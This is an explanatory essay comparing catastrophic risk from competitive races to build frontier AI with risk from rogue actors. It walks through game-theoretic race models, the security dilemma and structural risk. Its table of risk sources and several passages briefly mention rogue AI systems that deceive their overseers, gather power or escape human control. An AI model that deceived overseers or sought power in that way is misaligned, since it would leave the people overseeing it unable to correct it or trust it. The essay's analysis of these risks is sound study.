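# Catastrophic Risk from Competition to Build Frontier AI, Compared with Risk from Rogue Actors

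## The claim and the two kinds of risk it compares

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may contribute to disasters that kill millions, and researchers disagree about who is most likely to cause one. Many fear terrorists, cults and lone attackers, who could use AI to build a weapon. Others worry more about the companies and governments developing AI, because each takes risks for fear of falling behind. They think sensible people under this pressure are more dangerous than malicious people. Researchers have defended versions of this view for several years, and people at AI companies have publicly expressed parts of it.

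In a simple example of competitive risk, two companies each plan eight weeks of safety tests before releasing a new AI model. Each hears a false rumour that the other is nearly ready to release, so both cut the tests to three weeks. One of them ships a model with a fault that testers would have found in the sixth week. By the time anyone finds it, the model is running software in hospitals and power stations. Nobody in either company wanted harm, and most of the staff would have preferred the longer tests.

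*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) illustrates the malicious kind of risk with a story about an extremist group that has tried for years to engineer a deadly virus and failed because it lacks the expertise. A biotechnology start-up gives approved researchers access to an AI model for bioengineering, and the model leaks within weeks. The group uses it to design the virus, produce it in large amounts and get around the controls on raw materials. The virus spreads unnoticed for months and kills millions.

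### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer or state to move faster or take less care because rivals might get ahead. This is often called an "arms race", but the term is loose. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) points out that only a minority of the capabilities at stake are entirely military, and that weapons do not make an economy more productive once they exist. AI does, so a country that slows down gives up income as well as power.

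A rogue actor is a malicious individual or small non-state group that sets out to cause mass harm. The term is easily confused with rogue AI, which is a system that escapes human control. Semafor's summary of an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished three dangers: AI that seizes power by itself, autocratic states that use AI for repression, and individuals who create bioweapons. Only the bioweapons case involves a rogue actor. The categories can overlap, since a malicious person could deliberately release an AI agent that nobody controls.

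Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, but definitions vary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, also counts a financial loss above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democratic institutions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) limits the word to events that affect about a tenth of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would therefore meet the first paper's definition but fall far short of the second's. A high threshold probably favours the view that competition is worse, because two nuclear-armed states could do harm on that scale, while few small groups could without a weapon that spreads by itself.

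### Accident, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI risk used to divide dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, and accidents cover systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means examining how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation shapes the technology.

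Their example is from the First World War. According to one prominent account, which historians still debate, Europe's railways helped cause the war. Timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Governments acting largely in self-defence ended up in a general war, even though the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them.

In a smaller example that involves AI directly, an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.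 Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that more or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

This suggests a test for structural risk, which is whether the danger would stay roughly the same if one person or organisation behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it is often more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. In the example of the two companies, a more cautious chief executive at one would keep the full eight weeks of tests, but the other company would still ship after three. In the virus example, police could stop the attack by arresting the group, but another group could still download the same leaked model. Even malicious use therefore has a structural side once the means are freely available.

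Governments can change the structure of competition within a country through regulation and liability law that bind every firm, but no authority can do the same for competition between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents but still expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did and gained a speed advantage.

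### Why a race is a cause and not a type of disaster

Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risk into four sources, each with its own kind of cause.

| Source | Kind of cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists engineer a pathogen with AI help |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Armies automate retaliation because their rivals might |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | A company leaks a dangerous model, or thieves steal it |
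| Rogue AIs | Internal | A system deceives its overseers and gathers power |

Rogue actors are only part of the malicious use category. Hendrycks and colleagues also include governments and corporations that use AI to entrench their own power, and Grey and Segerie include states among those who misuse AI. An estimate of the risk from "misuse" therefore covers more than rogue actors, and treating it as an estimate for rogue actors alone overstates the risk they pose.

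The entry for the race is odd in a different way, because a race kills people only indirectly, by making events such as a pathogen release, a missile strike or a power grid failure more likely or more severe. Grey and Segerie account for this by treating race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", separate from their three categories of risk: misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and systemic effects on society. Saeri and colleagues instead list competitive dynamics as one of the 24 risks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, though their own definition also describes indirect harm, caused by the unsafe and error-prone systems that hurried developers release.

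A single catastrophe can involve both a race and a rogue actor. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a chain in which a company under competitive pressure spends less on information security, one of its models leaks, and a malicious person obtains it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of ten possible catastrophes, four come from a race with no malicious person involved, three come from attackers using a model that a hurried company failed to protect, two come from attackers who would have succeeded anyway, and one has nothing to do with either. Ending the race would prevent seven of the ten, and stopping every rogue actor would prevent five. These add up to twelve because the three mixed cases count in both, so the risk cannot be divided into separate shares for each cause. It is more useful to compare how far the total would fall if competition eased with how far it would fall if rogue actors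 disappeared.

How much of the risk from rogue AI should be attributed to competition depends partly on how hard AI systems are to control. If a system escapes control because its developer skipped tests to beat a rival, competition deserves much of the blame. If control is so hard that a single careful developer with no rivals would also have failed, competition deserves less, perhaps only for making the failure happen sooner. Attributing all loss of control to competition assumes that the careful developer would have succeeded, and whether it would have is a hard technical question.

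### The claim step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Competition leads developers and states to take less care.
2. Suspicion between rivals makes this worse.
3. The competitors hold most of the dangerous capability.
4. Rogue actors can do much less, or governments and companies can contain them.
5. So competition is the larger source of catastrophic risk.

Each step in the argument needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about arguments for AI catastrophe in general, where support for one step is often mistaken for support for the whole argument. Premises 1 and 2 concern a change in risk, but the conclusion concerns its size. Competition could double a very small risk and still leave it below the risk from terrorists. Premises 3 and 4 have to close that gap, and they depend on each other because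 rogue actors may get their capabilities through leaks from competitors.

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to asserting the whole argument. They write that a failure to stop AI races "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe", meaning one from which humanity could not recover. They present this as their view and give no probability, and an existential catastrophe is a far higher threshold than a million deaths. In the same paper, they also rank malicious actors with AI among the most severe threats of the coming decades, and on bioweapons they worry more about non-state actors than states.

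Others defend parts of the argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn the United States that a race with China could end in defeat, war, or the loss of human control over superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state project to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, partly because rivals might go to war to stop it. An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), raised the possibility that talk of China as a technological menace could itself become a risk by feeding a sense of an arms race. Hyams (2026) makes the point for a business readership in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*.

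Some of the bluntest statements come from the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a statement that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (reproduced in Smith (2026), *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial race to the bottom can make both loss of control and misuse more acute, and called for slower progress in capabilities. Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can turn an AI system into a weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how well the developer tests them. This supports premise 1 and complicates premise 4, because containing rogue actors would then depend on the care that competition is supposed to erode.

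Most of these authors compare racing with slowing down, or with the threat from China. They say much less about how racing compares with terrorism, which is the comparison the conclusion depends on.

### Who is competing in late 2026

Only a few companies build frontier AI, and they are clearly racing one another. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX; the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes an outright race for customers and investors' money, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and doubts that the leading company should decide how fast development may go. Whether the American and Chinese governments are also racing is disputed. In 2024 a US congressional advisory commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence,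 meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. President Donald Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues report both statements but judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### The game theory behind the claim

Three terms from economics recur in the literature. The two companies from the opening case can illustrate them if each company gets a score for each outcome, with higher scores being better for that company.

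| | B keeps the full tests | B cuts the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the full tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A cuts the tests | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A scores one point more by cutting the tests, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both cut the tests and score 2, when both could have scored 3 by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither company can gain by changing its choice alone. If A goes back to full tests while B does not, A drops from 2 to 1, so good intentions at one company do not help much.

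An externality is a harm, such as pollution, that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. Hendrycks and colleagues give a military example. Leaders believe that automating their weapons carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, possibly causing human extinction, and that holding back carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Leaders who consider defeat as bad as extinction may accept the 10 per cent risk, which also falls on people in neutral countries who are not part of the war. Among companies, the market does little to correct this problem. Companies gain business by fixing faults that customers notice, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that they get no reliable reward for guarding against rare and uncertain catastrophes.

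The companies may keep racing even though a large enough disaster would harm them too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model in which this shared danger does not restrain competitors, because a loss that strikes all of them alike does not affect each one's decision whether to wait. But the scores in the table are an assumption, and other scores give a different game. In some of the cases in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the feared catastrophe is bad enough that both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each keeps racing because it fears the other will not stop.

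## How competition leads developers to accept more risk

The two companies in the earlier table could only keep their tests or cut them. Real developers choose how careful to be, and the speed, money or performance they give up to be more careful is the safety cost. Economists and political scientists have modeled when competitors take less care, and how much less. They chose most of the numbers for illustration, so the models cannot establish how large the risk is. The first premise is that competition leads developers to take less care, and the models are more useful for showing what that depends on.

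### A leader, a follower and the gap between them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work starts from this model. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

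Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, the chance that its own AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the trailing team then gets 1 − e. The leader can raise its safety only to the point where the trailing team is indifferent between the two:

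s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the top team takes every precaution when its lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team regardless of how many other teams compete.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The trailing team could win with a safety level of 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win has the same expected payoff, a 0.5 chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the 0.6 that a rival's success is worth, so the trailing team has no reason to try. If enmity rises to 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent, even though neither team's skill has changed. The trailing team never builds anything in this version of the model, but the leader takes these risks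 to stop it from winning. If the teams are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions.

Both teams know that a disaster is possible and take full account of what they would lose in one. They still accept the risk, because each increase in a team's safety gives its rival a better chance of getting ahead.

More teams usually make things worse, because the gap between the best and the second best tends to shrink. With n teams the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so the average chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) as long as µ is smaller than e. If µ is 0.5 and enmity is 0.8, that comes to 79 per cent with two teams and 90 per cent with five. There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With enmity of 0.5 and µ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster slightly,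 from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. (What teams know about one another has further effects, which belong with the discussion of suspicion.)

A large µ means that skill decides the race and that skimping on precautions helps little. Armstrong and colleagues find that risk always falls as µ rises, and suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. Much of the pessimism in the model's results therefore comes from its assumption that each unit of care reduces progress by exactly one unit.

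### Why a shared disaster may fail to deter

The algebra in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why a shared danger need not restrain competitors. Two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system turns out safe, which happens with probability π. Otherwise a shared hazard strikes, a disaster that costs each state D whichever of them caused it. In a winner-take-all race the two payoffs are:

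- first mover: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when the two are compared. Going first is better than following whenever πV is larger than I, however large D is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. Going first is better than following if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the first mover can expect a gain only if it is worth more than 37.5. The range between those values is the paper's "suicide region". At a prize of 25, for instance, the first mover expects to lose 10 and the follower 20, so each would rather go first. A worse disaster makes the region larger. Doubling D to 200, for example, raises the upper limit to 62.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5.

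Good intentions can make this worse. If a state thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 per cent, going first also seems to protect the world from the rival's less safe system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities. With D at 100, the premium is 5, which lowers the smallest prize for which the state would deploy from 12.5 to 6.25. With D at 200, the state would deploy even for no prize. The people most afraid of a disaster then have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they also believe they are more careful than their rivals. Rendall and colleagues expect officials to reason in broadly this way, and think they might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

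The weak point of the result is the follower's payoff, which assumes that somebody will deploy. If both states hold back, both get 0, which is better than losing 10. The paper defends the assumption by modelling a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. It contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. It also discusses Abraham, Kavner and Moon's earlier model of the period before a race begins, where restraint is stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of moving first. The disaster therefore cancels out of a state's decision only if the state is sure its rival will not stop.

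*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gets a similar result without a race to a single finish. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they set off a catastrophe that ruins all players. Only the loosest player's choice affects whether that happens, so a player more careful than its loosest rival is less competitive without reducing the risk, and has a reason to loosen too. In equilibrium all players are equally reckless, and the one that most wants to win determines how reckless they can be.

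The outcome then depends on how much a stronger technology improves a player's odds of winning. Suppose two players consider the catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good. If a technology that is 10 per cent stronger improves a player's odds by about a third, Polborn's formula gives a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium. If the same advantage multiplies the odds by 17, the chance is 42 per cent. There is also always an equilibrium in which every player drops all restraint, because being careful achieves nothing when everyone else is reckless.

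With five players, those figures fall to about 4 and 32 per cent, so in this model two rivals are more dangerous than many. A small gain in strength is less likely to beat four opponents than one, so players have less reason to take risks for it. *Racing to the Precipice* usually finds that extra teams increase the danger, because they narrow the leader's lead. Both effects seem plausible, and we cannot tell from these models whether a world with fewer frontier companies would be safer.

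A large shared hazard can restrain competitors if slowing down reduces it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Instead of racing, the firms can pace themselves by deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research can keep up. When the hazard is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the hazard is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

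This contradicts the preemption result because the two models describe different decisions. In the preemption model, deployment is a single irreversible step, and a state that waits does not reduce the danger from its rival. In the other model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger and can start again later. Ordinary AI development, with a new system every few months, looks more like the second. The preemption model fits better if some system would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

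The "low" hazard at which firms race may also be higher than it sounds. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if they race and by 5 per cent if they pace. Both then earn more by racing as long as the hazard stays below 5 per cent a year. At a steady 4 per cent, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about a third. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted any of society's losses.

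### When a competitor cuts corners

Pressure to take risks depends on who is behind and how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one that is behind has little capability, that state does not deploy the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and it is not far behind, it deploys the technology despite the risk.

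A simplified version of its choice shows why. Suppose victory is worth 0, a disaster −1 and defeat −e, and the state will certainly lose if it waits. Deploying at once gives it a 30 per cent chance of victory, a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 60 per cent chance of defeat. Waiting is worth −e and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6e, so the state deploys if e is above 0.25. If poorer technology reduces its chance of victory to 2 per cent and the chance of disaster stays the same, it deploys only if e is above 0.83. A moderately hostile state, with e between 0.25 and 0.83, would therefore deploy only with the better technology.

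A close race can therefore be safer than one with a frustrated but capable state in second place. Once that state catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and it has a fair chance of winning without gambling. A tie was the worst case in *Racing to the Precipice*, but the states in this model learn as they go, so they gain from waiting. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this argument with laboratory evidence that participants who fell behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often.

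Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements can lead rivals to take more risk. If rivals are avoiding the most powerful version of a technology because it is too dangerous, they may start using it once it is somewhat safer. This effect, called risk compensation, can reduce or even reverse the benefit of safety research. When hostility is so high that both sides would use the most powerful version anyway, safety research lowers the risk without this offsetting effect.

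Greater hostility never lowers the risk in this model, so the argument about catastrophe applies differently to companies and states. A company that loses a race loses money and perhaps its independence, but a government may fear losing its sovereignty and would accept more risk to avoid that.

### How much faster

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. It models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control would fall from 75 to 6 per cent.

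Gan explains the gap by calculating how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, before a company accepts it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough, because delay costs the companies only the interest on later profits. A company acting alone ignores the losses a catastrophe would cause its two rivals, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 per cent. Competition for customers and commercial leadership adds another 7.5 percentage points. A racing company therefore rejects an extra month of delay if it would reduce the hazard by less than about 8.3 per cent, 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

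How much of the extra risk comes from the commercial contest depends on the order in which one removes the causes.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The rest comes from each company ignoring its rivals' losses. At the lower level of danger, that matters more on average than the contest does.

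The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs to the model, which Gan took from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Gan then adjusted the strength of competition until the simulated companies put half their computing power into capability research. The model's own results are the 69 months and the 6 per cent. The model cannot reproduce such a fast race if the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys do not ask about a race at full speed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who thinks the risk is that low has reason not to rely on the estimate of 69 months. A rule that delayed completion by at most a year would lengthen the period to 30 months and lower the risk to 47 per cent, which is a smaller effect but perhaps closer to what governments could agree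 on.

In the model, voluntary restraint also works much less well than a binding rule. If one of the three companies slows to the coordinated pace, the others cut capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring. Requiring more safety work leads to the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies race harder, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects the race to continue as fast as before under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

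### Whether racing pays even for a selfish player

This argument assumes that a developer benefits from going faster. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputed that in Time in 2023. Grace argued that somebody can always get ahead and win a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case even a selfish developer loses by rushing. Grace compares the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because somebody else might.

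The earlier essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes the games behind the argument. A side loses one unit by building. A side that builds alone also takes ten units from the other, but if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses ten. The table shows the average result for side A.

| | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −10 |
| A builds | −1 | −6 |

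Side A does best by copying side B. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. In the same game, if the chance of doom is below 45 per cent, each side should build regardless of what the other does, which is the ordinary arms race. Above 90 per cent, neither should ever build. Grace stresses that the payoffs are made up and that extinction is worse than ten times the cost of a research programme.

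If the loss from doom is 100 units instead of 10, the lower boundary drops from 45 to about 8 per cent, while the upper one stays at 90. A player who dreads extinction this much would refuse to start a race even at a modest risk, yet would still join one that a rival had started. The upper boundary stays put because, once the rival is building, the disaster threatens both sides whatever the other one does, which is also why D dropped out of the preemption model. The two accounts therefore mostly describe different decisions, with Grace right about starting a race and the preemption model right about following a rival into one.

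The table assumes that a second builder adds no danger of its own. If it does, following becomes less attractive. Safety work may also benefit the other side. In one of Grace's examples, the rival puts everything into speed, unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. The best reply is to give up the race and work only on safety, because making the likely winner half safe is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. This holds only if the rival uses the research and its victory would be much less bad than extinction.

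Companies that say they must race may therefore be wrong about their own interests. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes whether people are racing from whether their situation rewards it. For example, cities could all race to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether soldiers are inside. This weakens the claim that catastrophe would come from rational behaviour, but it weakens the first premise much less, because developers who wrongly believe that racing benefits them will shorten their tests just as much.

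### Whether the pace is too fast, and whether safety sells

Some critics accept that competition speeds up development but deny that it makes development too fast. They argue that the people who run AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else and would share in the wealth and longer lives that AI might bring, so these leaders already take into account much of what society should. If they press ahead, it may be mainly because they think the risk is small. That would be a disagreement about facts, which a pact between companies would not resolve. The critics said that companies would lobby for a general slowdown if they wanted one, and that they were not doing so.

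By September 2026, Amodei had called for pacing, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh report. More than 1,300 computer scientists had also signed an open letter asking the US government to back the tools that pacing would need. Public support is easy to give, and some people suspect that established firms want protection from new competitors, but this support is close to the evidence that the critics said was missing.

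An executive who expects rivals to go ahead anyway weighs only the risk that one more company adds, not the whole risk, against the full benefit of leading rather than trailing. Even someone who sincerely does not want to die can decide that this benefit is worth a small increase in risk.

The critics have a stronger case when they object to what the models leave out. Gan's 69 months is the pace that would suit the companies best. It doesn't count what patients and customers would lose by waiting longer for useful AI, or what everyone outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe. The first omission makes the coordinated pace look better than it is, and the second makes it look worse. The models give good reasons to expect companies to take less care when they compete, but whether today's pace is wrong depends on how large the danger is, which none of the models measures.

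Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that competition need not reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome. Customers reward reliability, even if they give companies little reason to guard against rare catastrophes.

The two kinds of safety work only partly overlap. A model that follows instructions more reliably is easier for its developer to control, but it is also more useful to someone planning an attack unless the developer trains it to refuse. So competition may well make AI better behaved in daily use but do little for the protections that matter most for preventing catastrophe, or even weaken them.

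### How much depends on winner-take-all stakes

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. All of the most severe results above depend on stakes of this kind. The suicide region disappears if winner and loser share the prize equally, and in the numerical example guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent would be enough. Polborn's players become extremely reckless only when a slight advantage nearly decides the contest. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader takes every precaution once its lead exceeds the enmity between teams, so a small lead is enough when teams would not much mind a rival's success.

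Other results hold even without a single winner. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* earn steady profits with no prize for finishing first, but they still race when the hazard is low. In Gan's model, removing the reward for speed lengthens the period from 18 to 55 months, but the remaining risk is 12 per cent, twice the level under a common rule, because each company still ignores its rivals' losses.

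Competition can do harm even when it is far from winner-take-all. In Gan's main case, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three are level. That advantage is enough to produce the 18-month race. Making the contest half as decisive lengthens the race to 29 months and lowers the risk to 49 per cent.

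Fairly ordinary commercial rivalry can lead companies to accept more risk, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The models predict that states will race into near-certain loss only if the prize leaves the loser with almost nothing. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be worth that much, so governments have to act on what they believe and what they think their rivals believe.

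## How suspicion between rivals can start or speed up a race

The two companies in the opening example cut their safety tests because of a false rumour, although both would have preferred to finish them. This is an example of strategic panic, meaning rushed or aggressive action driven by fear of what a rival is about to do, often based on poor information. The term has no fixed technical meaning and can cover at least three kinds of behaviour.

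A company may cut its tests because it hears that a rival is about to release a model. If the evidence for the rumour is good, this can be a rational response to uncertainty, even if the rumour turns out to be false. If the evidence is weak, the cause may be misperception, with managers reading too much into the rumour because they already think the rival is reckless. In other cases, the mistake comes from haste, because the board has to decide by the evening and nobody checks the rumour. Better analysts can reduce misperception, and a later deadline can reduce haste. A rational fear goes away only if the company can see more of what its rival is doing or the rival becomes less threatening.

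In practice the three are hard to separate. During the Second World War the United States did not know how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give this as one reason it put speed ahead of safety. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable on the evidence of the time, but Germany failed to build one. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said afterwards that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail.

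### Reciprocal fear and the security dilemma

The American economist Thomas Schelling described how this happens in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot for fear that the burglar is about to, and the burglar, realizing this, has a reason to shoot first. Doubt about what the other expects can therefore lead either of them to shoot, even if neither wishes the other harm. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and was thinking mainly of nuclear forces.

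The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, is slower and can arise even when no one is about to attack. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. They respond in kind, and the first state takes their response as proof that it was right to worry. For example, a government might build a huge data centre to avoid depending on foreign AI, and a rival might see this as a bid for dominance and build a larger one.

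Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage over defenders and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Advanced AI may meet both conditions. Some strategists expect the first state with superintelligence to overwhelm everyone else, and the same general-purpose model can find security holes for people who want to fix them and for people who want to exploit them.

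Suspicion can also be correct. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two ways wars begin. In a spiral, both sides mainly want security, and each threat frightens the other into a further threat, so reassurance helps. When deterrence fails, one side does want to expand, and concessions persuade it that nobody will resist. The usual examples are 1914 for the spiral and the 1930s for failed deterrence. Frightened and ambitious states both build weapons, so a government may be unable to tell which kind of rival it faces. People who blame an AI race on suspicion assume a spiral, while people who want their own country to race usually assume that the rival is ambitious. Either group's advice could be disastrous if its assumption is wrong.

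### A trust dilemma in numbers

Two states, A and B, can either hold back from building a dangerous system or race to build it. Higher scores are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This is a trust dilemma like Grace's, in which A does best by copying B. If A is unsure what B will do, its choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B racing. Holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Racing is better when p is above one third, so a state can think its rival will probably hold back and still race.

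If the score for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5 − 3p on average, which is always at least one point more than holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Reassurance alone doesn't help, because A would race even against a rival it trusted completely. Much of the disagreement about AI races is over whether the score for racing alone is closer to 3 or 5.

Schelling's reciprocal fear can push a side over the threshold for racing in the first version of the game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A sees a 20 per cent chance that B is determined to race, which is too low to make A race. But A also sees a 20 per cent chance that a peaceful B would race because it distrusts A. The total chance that B races is then 0.2 plus 0.2 of the remaining 0.8, or 36 per cent, and A should race. If B reasons in the same way, both race, even though each was probably peaceful and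 thought the other probably was too.

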